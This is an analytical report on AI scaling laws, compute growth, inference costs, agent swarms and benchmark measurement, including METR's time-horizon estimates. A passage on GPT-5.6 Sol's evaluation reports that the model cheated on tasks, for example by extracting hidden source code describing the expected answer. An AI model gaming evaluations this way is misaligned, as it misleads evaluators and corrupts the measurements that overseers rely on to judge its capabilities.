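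Running out of text can also flatten the curve while the scaling law still holds. Suppose a developer has 1.4 trillion tokens and can't get more. However large the model becomes, the loss from finite text stays at about 0.08, and total loss levels off at 1.89 instead of 1.82. On a plot against compute, this looks like a plateau in scaling, but the formula predicts it. Kaplan and colleagues had already found that loss improves predictably as long as parameters and data grow together, and that returns diminish when one of them is held fixed.

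### Reinforcement learning

Since 2024, developers have put more and more compute into reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September of that year, it published two charts of accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. One plots accuracy against RL compute and the other against inference compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale. The points on each chart form a nearly straight line, so the returns to compute were roughly logarithmic.

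Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) sets out Ord's comparison of the two slopes. Increasing inference compute 100-fold raises accuracy from about 20% to about 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raises it only from about 33% to about 66%. The RL line is about half as steep, so RL needs about twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. Ord therefore estimates that going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the RL compute. By the same rule, a tenfold increase in RL compute improves accuracy about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute.

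The 10,000-fold estimate depends on how one extends the line. At 33 points per hundredfold increase in compute, a gain of 60 points takes about 4,300 times the compute. If accuracy instead follows a logistic curve, the same gain takes about 11,000 times the compute. This 2.5-fold difference hardly affects the conclusion that RL scales worse than inference, but it shows that the charts support only a rough estimate.

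Epoch AI's more basic objection is that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes and the slopes rest on a handful of points, although later comparisons between o1, o3 and GPT-5 are broadly consistent with Ord's estimate. The slope also varies with the training method. In one experiment, a newer RL method had more than twice the slope of an older one on comparable benchmarks, though at much smaller scales than o1. When compute is on a log scale, doubling the slope reduces the compute multiple needed for a given gain to its square root, so 10,000 times as much compute would become 100 times. Some of Ord's other critics argue that RL curves are S-shaped, with ceilings that depend on the method and the training problems. If so, a slope from OpenAI's first two reasoning models may be a poor guide to today's models.

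Ord's explanation is that RL has been worthwhile despite its slope because it started small. If pre-training takes 1 unit of compute and RL takes 1% as much, a tenfold increase in RL raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.10 units, or by 9%. Once RL takes as much compute as pre-training, the same tenfold increase raises the total from 2 units to 11, or by a factor of 5.5. The accuracy gain is the same in both cases. Accuracy can therefore flatten abruptly against total training compute while still rising in a straight line against the log of RL compute.

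### Paying for every answer

A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all later use, but inference costs recur with each answer. If a developer spends $100 million on extra training and the model answers a billion questions, the improvement costs 10 cents per answer. If usage grows tenfold, it costs 1 cent. If the developer instead gets the same improvement by making the model think longer, at 10 cents per answer, that cost stays the same however many people use the model. Ord argues that RL gains come largely from enabling models to make good use of longer reasoning, so progress through RL adds a recurring inference cost.

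Epoch AI agrees about the mechanism but disputes that the burden lasts. The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability has fallen by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only by a factor of about three in those eight months, equivalent to about five in a year. If costs fell tenfold each year, a task that costs $50,000 at first would cost $500 two years later.

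Both sides can be right, because Ord tracks spending per task on the hardest tasks the newest model can manage, which has risen, while Epoch AI tracks spending on a fixed task, which has fallen. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports both that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with costlier models and that the price of any given score has dropped remarkably fast. Falling prices don't lower the cost of being first, and that cost matters most to a developer at the frontier. Epoch AI adds that benchmarks may exaggerate the fall, since small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on them and tend to be brittle elsewhere.

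Rising spending per task may also just mean that the tasks are bigger. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes measuring cost as a share of what a human would charge. Suppose a model does a one-hour job for $10 when a person would charge $100, and its successor does a two-hour job for $20 when a person would charge $200. The cost has doubled, but the share is still 10%. Progress of this kind can continue indefinitely. If each doubling of task length instead takes eight times the compute, which Redwood Research considers plausible beyond a certain length for work that is easy to check, the share quadruples each time. It rises from 10% to 40% to 160%, so after two doublings the human is cheaper.

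Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was sustainable, but it illustrates this with made-up data. Ord suspects that costs have grown faster than task length, but in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* he describes his evidence from METR's limited data as weak and noisy. Comparing the doubling times of inference cost and task length would do much to settle the question.

### Many agents on one problem

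Developers can also use inference compute to run many copies of a model at once. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that around 10,000 agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, in an 88-hour run. Some OpenAI researchers have called swarms of agents a new scaling law.

Naam argued in October 2026 that extra agents mostly increase speed and do much less to solve harder problems. He ranks types of returns by how much more input it takes to double the output. For a power law with exponent 0.2, doubling takes 32 times the input, and with 0.1 it takes 1,024 times. Logarithmic returns are worse in the long run, and worse still are curves on which each tenfold increase in input adds less than the one before. Naam places the clearest results for larger teams of agents in the last two groups, though he wishes there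 were more data.

Models of runaway AI progress assume that returns to extra researchers are far better than logarithmic. In an illustrative model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, which Naam cites, doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the number of papers. A 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues assumes that doubling research labour multiplies the rate of software improvement by about 2.6, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.4. If returns to extra agents are logarithmic, these models greatly overstate what a data centre full of AI researchers would achieve.

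Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 support the point about speed. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that most of the gain came from increasing the number of agents from 1 to 10. With two hours to work, 100 agents were far ahead of 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. Performance therefore keeps rising as agents are added when time is short, but flattens early when there is more time.

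Ord has estimated how much extra agents speed up the work. Economists describe a team of n workers as n^λ times as fast as one worker, where λ is 1 if the work divides perfectly and lower if people get in each other's way. Ord puts λ at 0.5 to 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, similar to estimates for human teams. A hundred agents would then work 10 to 25 times as fast as one, but use 4 to 10 times as much labour in total. If the same range applied to the Navier–Stokes run, which used a newer model, a single agent would have needed between one and about six years.

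Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, said he had no evidence that the run needed 10,000 agents. He said 1,000 might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not tested this because such runs are so expensive. He gave the model most of the credit and the swarm less than 10%.

The evidence is mixed on whether teams of AI agents can do things that a single agent can't. Stanford researchers gave single agents and teams equal compute on two reasoning benchmarks, and the single agent was almost always the best or tied for best, according to The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*. Teams did better when the researchers corrupted the input text. But the study used older models such as Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI now trains some models specifically to work with other agents.

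In September 2026, researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, found that teams of agents outscored single agents on certain benchmarks, even when the single agent had plenty of time and resources. On one task, only the team finished. Teams had the greatest advantage on long tasks where agents could check progress along the way. AI research, Naam's main concern, fits that description, so his pessimism may apply least there.

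### When poor returns are worth paying for

Diminishing returns don't show that the next unit of compute will buy too little to justify its price. In an invented case, a $1 billion training run yields a product worth $20 billion, and each tenfold increase in spending doubles the product's value:

| Cost of training | Value of product | Extra cost | Extra value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $20 billion | | |
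| $10 billion | $40 billion | $9 billion | $20 billion |
| $100 billion | $80 billion | $90 billion | $40 billion |

Returns diminish from the start, as value per dollar falls from 20 to 4 to 0.8. The second run is still clearly worth its cost, but the third is not. Where a developer should stop depends on the value of the improvement, which a scaling law for loss does not measure.

Ord makes a similar argument in *The Scaling Paradox*. Early believers in scaling saw that they could increase spending thousands of times before it exceeded what a large company could afford, and that a system able to replace much of human labour would justify almost any development cost. He adds that revenue may grow much faster than technical quality. If revenue rose faster than spending, developers would get increasing returns in dollars despite diminishing returns in accuracy. Competition would then favour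 a few companies that each invested as much as they could.

Task length gives a crude measure of what quality is worth. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, a participant points out that if employers pay a constant hourly wage, a task twice as long is worth twice as much, which can't offset a cost that more than doubles. The participant finds this implausibly simple and asks whether anyone has evidence on how the value of models changes with their capabilities. A model that can finish a whole project may be worth more than one that can only do each half separately, since nobody has to supervise the handover.

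Spending has risen fast. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, even as progress has accelerated. Investors who pay those prices must expect the value to keep up, but they could be wrong.

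Developers can also reduce the energy and time that a given amount of compute takes. Lu separates the compute in the scaling law, which is the amount of calculation the model's design implies, from the electricity and time needed to carry it out. If hardware and software become twice as efficient, a developer can do twice the calculation with the same energy. The curve of performance against calculation keeps its shape, but performance for a given amount of energy improves. Lu therefore interprets diminishing returns as a rising burden that repeated efficiency gains have to offset.

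### Whether the laws still hold

Work from 2025 and 2026 gives no clear sign that the pre-training law has broken, but offers little direct evidence that it holds at the largest scales. Lu interprets earlier research, without adding new measurements, to argue that the relation between compute and loss has survived changes in model architecture and numerical precision. Lu also notes that researchers have not agreed on a mathematical form for the returns to RL or inference, so neither has an established law yet.

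Ord has said he has no reason to think that loss has gone off trend, but he is less sure that lower loss makes models more capable. He suggests that if a model were trained on Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes, its prediction error would keep falling but its practical abilities would not improve. He thinks something similar has begun to happen with ordinary text, because GPT-4-level models had already learned from most of the best writing available. He points to the muted reception of GPT-4.5 in 2025, around the time when others were already speaking of a wall. His critics reply that GPT-4.5 had only about 10 to 15 times GPT-4's compute, compared with 70-fold increases between earlier generations, and still scored far higher than GPT-4 on software tasks.

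Capability measured against raw training compute may even have improved faster recently. According to Noahpinion, METR determined that faster growth in training compute had not caused the late-2025 acceleration in Anthropic's version of the ECI, so each multiplication of training compute came with a larger gain than before. METR guesses that AI's own contribution to Anthropic's research accounts for most of the speed-up. The underlying data are private, and better methods could raise the index in this way without changing the exponents of the pre-training law. Outsiders would need the final loss, parameter count and token count of recent training runs to test those exponents at the frontier.

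## Performance against calendar time

Developers rarely disclose how much compute a model took, but its release date is public, so most charts of AI progress put time on the horizontal axis. The shape of such a chart depends on how much models improve with each multiplication of compute and on how many such multiplications developers make in a year. Ord distinguishes progress per unit of resource from progress per year. Progress per year can slow while progress per unit of resource stays the same.

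### From compute to years

Suppose performance P has logarithmic returns to effective compute, which is efficiency A times training compute C:

P = a + b · ln(A × C).

If efficiency grows by a factor p each year and compute by a factor q, then

yearly gain in P = b · (ln p + ln q).

With p and q constant, this gives a straight line, as it did for the invented laboratory.

Now let compute grow fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, and set b at 6 points, which gives a yearly gain close to the 15 points of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Then compute growth slows:

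| | Compute growth | Efficiency growth | Yearly gain | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 4x | 3x | 14.9 points | |
| Compute slows, efficiency holds | 2x | 3x | 10.8 points | −28% |
| Efficiency slows in proportion | 2x | 1.73x | 7.5 points | −50% |
| Compute stops growing, efficiency holds | 1x | 3x | 6.6 points | −56% |

Fourfold annual growth in compute is two doublings a year, and threefold growth in efficiency is about 1.58, for a total of 3.58. If compute slows to one doubling a year and efficiency growth doesn't change, the total falls by 28%, to 2.58. But efficiency growth may slow too, because researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, which take compute. If it slows in proportion to compute growth, it falls to 0.79 doublings a year, and the total halves.

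In every row b is still 6, so a chart of performance against effective compute would show one straight line, with the later models closer together along it. If a gain of five ECI points doubles the time horizon, the horizon's doubling time would lengthen from 4 months to 5.6 months in the second row and 8 months in the third.

Progress slows more severely if a developer adds a fixed amount of compute each year. A developer that starts with one data centre and adds another of the same size every year gains 4.2 points from compute in the first year, 2.4 in the second and 1.7 in the third. A chart against calendar time can also hide a fall in b. If b fell from 6 to 4.5 while compute growth rose from fourfold to about ninefold a year, the line would stay straight.

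### The example of chip density

The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for half a century, a pattern known as Moore's law. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* describes this as constant growth of 35% a year, so the curve doesn't flatten when plotted against time with a logarithmic y-axis. But *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) calculates that a doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

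"Researchers" here means, as the OECD explains, the number of scientists a firm could employ if it spent its whole research budget on hiring them, so the figure also includes money spent on equipment. The wider thesis that ideas are getting harder to find is controversial, but even an Asterisk article whose title denies it calls Moore's law perhaps the most compelling evidence for it.

If growth is proportional to research effort, the effort of the early 1970s would increase transistor density by only about 2% a year at today's research productivity, and density would take 35 years to double. The industry kept density growing at a steady rate by spending more on research for each doubling. A forecaster who had only a chart of density over time could not have known how much the trend depended on rising budgets.

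### Tying the time horizon to compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, apply the same reasoning to METR's time horizon. Their model has two equations. In the first, the 50% time horizon Y is some function F of effective compute:

Y = F(A × C).

The second describes how efficiency improves, with E as the compute that researchers spend on experiments:

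dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ.

A positive β means that better algorithms are harder to improve on, as with chips, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. Dividing both sides by A gives efficiency's growth rate, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate stays constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so efficiency has to grow λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues argue that compute grows fast enough for efficiency growth to settle into this ratio within months.

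If training and experiments keep fixed shares of the total research compute, the two equations combine into

growth rate of Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth rate of research compute.

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Both the horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must also have been constant, which makes F a power law. (On an index where equal steps represent doublings of the horizon, returns to compute are logarithmic.) Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon, as in the third row of the table above.

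The paper estimates γ at about 0.45 and λ/β at about 0.95. With no change in algorithms, a tenfold increase in training compute would multiply the horizon by about 2.8. With algorithmic progress included, each doubling of research compute would produce about 0.89 doublings of the horizon. At OpenAI, the only company in the forecast, research compute and the horizon rose at nearly the same rate.

To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models that had nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute, using two open-weight families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the other horizons from benchmark scores. After they gave each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation. The trend flattened somewhat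 at the top, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama models on the same amount of text, which was too little for the largest ones. Adjusting for this raised the figure to 95%.

This evidence is thin, as the paper acknowledges, because it comes from two model families and some of the bend remains. It also bears on only one of the equations. Comparing models with the same algorithms can't show whether experimental compute drives algorithmic progress, and how serious a compute slowdown would be depends on whether it does.

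An appendix tests the assumption by adding human researchers as a second input. If staff keep growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduces the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses about 2.3-fold for OpenAI's staff since ChatGPT, which would make the reduction around 40%.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth stays near its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. They assumed that growth would stay at its 2029–2030 rate afterwards and that computation per dollar would keep improving as before. Under these assumptions, a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than simple extrapolation suggests.

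The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon is shorter today, so more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown. If the growth rate falls to a quarter, a milestone originally due one year into the slowdown arrives three years late, and one due two years in arrives six years late. Small changes in the starting trend can therefore change the result by years.

The model also excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI so fast that progress keeps accelerating without additional compute. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast applies only until such a process begins, if it ever does.

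### How long compute can keep growing

Growth in compute is growth in spending multiplied by growth in what a dollar buys. If spending rises 2.5-fold a year and the computation each dollar buys rises 1.4-fold, compute grows 3.5-fold a year, and a thousandfold increase takes five and a half years. If spending then levels off, compute grows only 1.4-fold a year, and the next thousandfold increase takes more than 20 years.

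With b at 6, such a change would reduce the yearly gain by 39% if efficiency kept growing threefold a year, and by 73% if efficiency growth slowed in the same proportion. Even the factor of 1.4 might not last, because improving chips has required ever more research spending.

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that the slowdown would begin before investors ran out of money, because larger projects take longer. Renting chips takes almost no time, and buying tens of thousands of them takes about half a year. A very large data centre takes one to three years to build, and a new chip factory takes four to five. Investors facing uncertain returns will probably scale up in stages, waiting to see what each stage earns before they pay for the next.

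Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year of waiting. At the time of the estimate, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and that was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the added waiting would delay that to around 2035. Growth over the ten years would then average about 1.5-fold a year.

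Epoch AI concedes that the effect could be smaller, perhaps four months of waiting per tenfold increase. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is typical. The argument also concerns a company's total stock of compute, so developers could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share.

So far, spending at one leading company shows no slowdown either. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has grown a little more than fourfold a year since 2023, to a yearly rate of nearly $40 billion, which is much faster than the growth Epoch AI started from. But Anthropic was small in 2023, and a company can grow quickly by renting capacity that others began building years earlier. These figures don't rule out the longer waits Epoch AI expects for the next, larger projects.

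A slowdown in spending growth around 2028 or 2029 is hard to avoid. If Anthropic's spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach an annual rate of $160 billion in late 2027, $640 billion in late 2028 and over $2.5 trillion in late 2029. Spending on that scale would need unprecedented revenue. The exact year of the slowdown is uncertain, but spending can't keep growing at its present rate into the 2030s.

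### Measured rates of progress

METR's first estimate, in 2025, was that the 50% time horizon doubled every seven months. Its report added that the pace since 2024 might be one doubling every three to five months, though only six data points supported this, according to *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the revised task suite of 2026. The revision added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. Tadepalli quotes the resulting doubling times for two periods:

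| Period | Doubling time of the 50% horizon | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 162–223 days | 3.6x |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 days | 6.9x |

The longer period includes the shorter one, so doublings before 2023 took more than 196 days on average. The line on a log-y plot therefore bends upward, and the horizon has grown faster than exponentially. (METR's correction of March 2026 made the recent slope slightly less steep.)

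The bend conflicts with Whitfill and colleagues' derivation, which needs a constant growth rate, and it also affects their estimate of a seven-year delay. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), the time horizon must double 3.8 times to reach a working month (about 167 hours) at 50% success, and 7.2 times at 80%. With seven-month doublings, it reaches the 80% milestone in 2030, about two years after OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. With 131-day doublings, it gets there in autumn 2028, so the slowdown would have little time to delay it. These dates are only extrapolations, but they show how much the delay depends on the assumed trend.

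The ECI has also grown faster since April 2024, by 90% on Epoch AI's earlier estimate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration more thoroughly on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and checked how well they predicted the following months. On the first three measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

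Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the data don't establish a precise rate. WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. Its results also cover only about a year before reasoning models, too little to reveal a modest change. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and RL works best. Progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

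Anthropic provides a third set of figures by calculating its own version of the ECI from internal as well as public benchmarks. Its scores followed a nearly straight line until Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that the size of the acceleration depends on where the new line begins. Starting at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. Starting one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28, but this second line depends almost entirely on a single new model. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd warned at the time that Mythos might be a fluke and that one data point should hardly change the estimated trend.

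Later models made it less likely that the speed-up was a fluke. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR raised this to 1.9 in its report of 5 November 2026, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, because it could include models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express lists three of these unreleased models, whose training finished between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably have called Mythos a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out. A change in pace can therefore take months to appear in charts of released models.

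### What caused the acceleration

The 2024 acceleration began as reasoning models appeared, but Epoch AI notes that several things changed within a few months. Developers used more inference compute, put more effort into RL, and had models write out their reasoning before answering. We can't determine from release dates how much each change contributed.

RL could have sped up progress temporarily because it started with a small share of training compute. Suppose total training compute grows fourfold a year while RL's share of it rises tenfold. RL compute then grows 40-fold a year, or 5.3 doublings. Once RL's share stops rising, RL compute grows only fourfold a year, or two doublings. If returns are logarithmic, the yearly gain from RL falls by 62%, even though performance plotted against RL compute follows the same curve. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would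 slow again in 2026 or 2027, when RL would make up a sizable fraction of compute spending. The Anthropic figures show no such slowdown through October 2026, but the predicted period isn't over.

METR studied the more recent acceleration from inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, examining data on training, compute and unreleased models and interviewing employees, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, but called this number very uncertain too.

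Taken at face value, these estimates mean that Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and reached 1.9 times with it. Most of AI's help came from assisting human researchers, since few of its contributions were fully autonomous.

Because the index rises with the logarithm of effective compute, a 1.9-fold speed-up through efficiency alone would require efficiency to grow about 28-fold a year, instead of threefold, in the example with fourfold compute growth. It seems more plausible that b also rose, meaning that each multiplication of effective compute now raises the index more. Training aimed at the skills that benchmarks measure could have this effect. METR cautions that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It adds that the estimate could be too low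 if AI takes over more research tasks.

Employees gave much higher figures in informal polls, where they estimated that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree. For example, if half the time between two models is spent waiting for training runs, doing the rest of the work instantly would only double the pace.

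Rising spending is the main alternative explanation. Garicano and Imas found that the cost per unit of progress is increasing, similar to the history of chips, and METR's estimate is compatible with that finding. Growth in experimental compute or staff could account for part of the remaining 20%. AI assistance is also partly a form of spending, since AI research assistants run on inference compute that the company must buy or divert from customers.

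Outsiders can't check METR's division between AI and other causes. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the redactions also prevented METR from publishing more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that disclosing them could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but said the exact amount is hard to determine.

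METR's independence still gives the conclusion some weight. It takes no payment for such work, and by Mowshowitz's account its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. It also found that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the speed-up. But METR's researchers are unsure how to interpret the evidence, so the 80% figure is best read as an informed judgement that AI caused most of the change. The figure also covers only one company.

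METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and has little confidence in this finding. AI's help with research could keep progress accelerating without more compute or staff if two conditions hold. The first is that doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI researchers. Tadepalli estimates 1.07 doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52, so this condition may or may not hold. The second, that AI takes over new kinds of research task fast enough, looks easier to meet.

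Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical and estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. Part of his case, written in September before METR's report, was that progress showed no runaway acceleration. Anthropic's speed-up weakens that argument, but it doesn't refute his estimate, because compute was still growing rapidly at the time.

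Tadepalli finds that the largest uncertainty is how fast efficiency improves on a fixed set of tasks, with plausible rates from about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year. If training efficiency improves at a similar range of rates and compute has been growing fourfold a year, stopping compute growth would reduce the yearly gain by 77% at the low end of the range and 41% at the high end. Those figures assume that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate, but in Whitfill and colleagues' model, efficiency improvements would slow too.

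## What flattens when capability is on the horizontal axis

Growth in compute and efficiency explains how fast models improve, but users notice an improvement only when a model can do something new for them. A chart of this effect puts capability on the horizontal axis and an output on the vertical axis, such as a test score, the length of task a model completes, or its success rate in real work. One more unit of capability can add three points to a test score while nearly tripling the length of task the model completes. In real work, the effect depends on which tasks people give the model and how reliable they need the results to be.

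### Scores near the maximum

On the ECI's logistic curve, equal steps in capability raise a benchmark score from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95% and then 98%. The gain per step shrinks from 23 points to 3, even though capability rises by the same amount each time.

FrontierMath scores passed through nearly all of this curve in under two years. When Epoch AI introduced the benchmark in late 2024, the best model solved about 2% of its problems, and the mathematician Terence Tao expected the hardest ones to remain beyond AI for several years. *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress* recounts that OpenAI claimed 25% for its o3 model just over a month later. Epoch AI added the hardest set, Tier 4, in July 2025, when the best score on it was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has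 fallen!* (2026). It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

A test saturates before the score reaches 100%, because each of the last few problems affects the capability estimate too much. On a test with 43 problems, solving 42 instead of 41 raises the score by 2.3 percentage points and the capability estimate from the logistic formula by 0.72 units. Going from 21 to 22 raises the estimate by only 0.09 units, about an eighth as much. A lucky guess or a slip can therefore change a strong model's estimated capability a lot. The formula gives an infinite value for any model that solves all 43, so the test can't separate two such models however much they differ.

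Faulty problems can flatten a score before it reaches 100%. Suppose 10% of a test's answer keys are wrong, and no correct solution matches them. A model that solves every problem then scores 90%, and scores level off there as models improve. Anyone who assumes the maximum is 100% would conclude that AI has stalled on the hardest tenth of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a revision that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. With errors on that scale, a plateau at 70% would have been weak evidence that models had stopped improving.

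When scores on a test stop rising, developers can give the same models a harder test to see whether the first was too easy to show further progress or the models have stopped improving. If newer models beat older ones on the harder test, capability is still rising. If they tie and many verified problems remain unsolved, capability may have levelled off. To find faulty problems, a reviewer can start with those that every strong model fails. When several models give the same "wrong" answer, the answer key may be wrong, although models trained on similar text can also share a mistake.

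### Running out of long tasks

METR's time horizon has no maximum, but *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. To locate a 50% horizon, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon.

Suppose a model passes 90% of 20-hour tasks, which are near the top of METR's range. Its 50% horizon has to be extrapolated beyond the data, so the estimate depends on the fitted curve's slope, β. The horizon is 180 hours if β is 1 and 1,620 hours if β is ½. For a model that passes half of its 20-hour tasks, the horizon is 20 hours whatever the slope.

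METR (2026) ran into the limits of its suite when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software setup. On one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends heavily on how METR treats such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
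|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks, so it had very few results for estimating the top of the curve.

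The recent trend on a chart depends on which of these numbers it uses. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. If GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is 11.3 hours, progress seems to have stopped by June, but if it is 71 hours, the horizon has doubled two and a half times in under five months. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

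### Small gains in accuracy, large gains in length

A benchmark marks each question separately, but many jobs are a chain of steps in which one uncorrected mistake spoils the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. The length it completes half the time is

n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

If a model gets each step right with independent probability p, and any error fails the task, it has a 50% chance of completing a task of ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Less than one extra point of accuracy makes the task ten times as long because it cuts the error rate from 1% to 0.1%. When p is close to 1, the length is approximately 0.69 / (1 − p), which is a hyperbola.

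The same five steps in capability can therefore look quite different in the two outputs, if accuracy per step follows the logistic curve:

| Capability above difficulty | Accuracy per step | Gain in accuracy | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 50% | | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 23 points | 2.2 |
| 2 | 88% | 15 points | 5.5 |
| 3 | 95% | 7 points | 14 |
| 4 | 98% | 3 points | 38 |
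| 5 | 99.3% | 1 point | 103 |

Toward the bottom of the table, each unit of capability adds almost nothing to accuracy but multiplies the length by about 2.7. The length keeps growing this way only while the error rate keeps falling. If 0.1% of steps fail for a reason that greater capability can't fix, such as an unreliable tool, the length can't rise above 693 steps.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue from this formula that tests made of short questions can make progress look slower than it is. They also measured how long models can carry out a plan without a mistake. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On every turn, they gave it another word, and it had to look up the number and add it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so it isolates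 execution errors.

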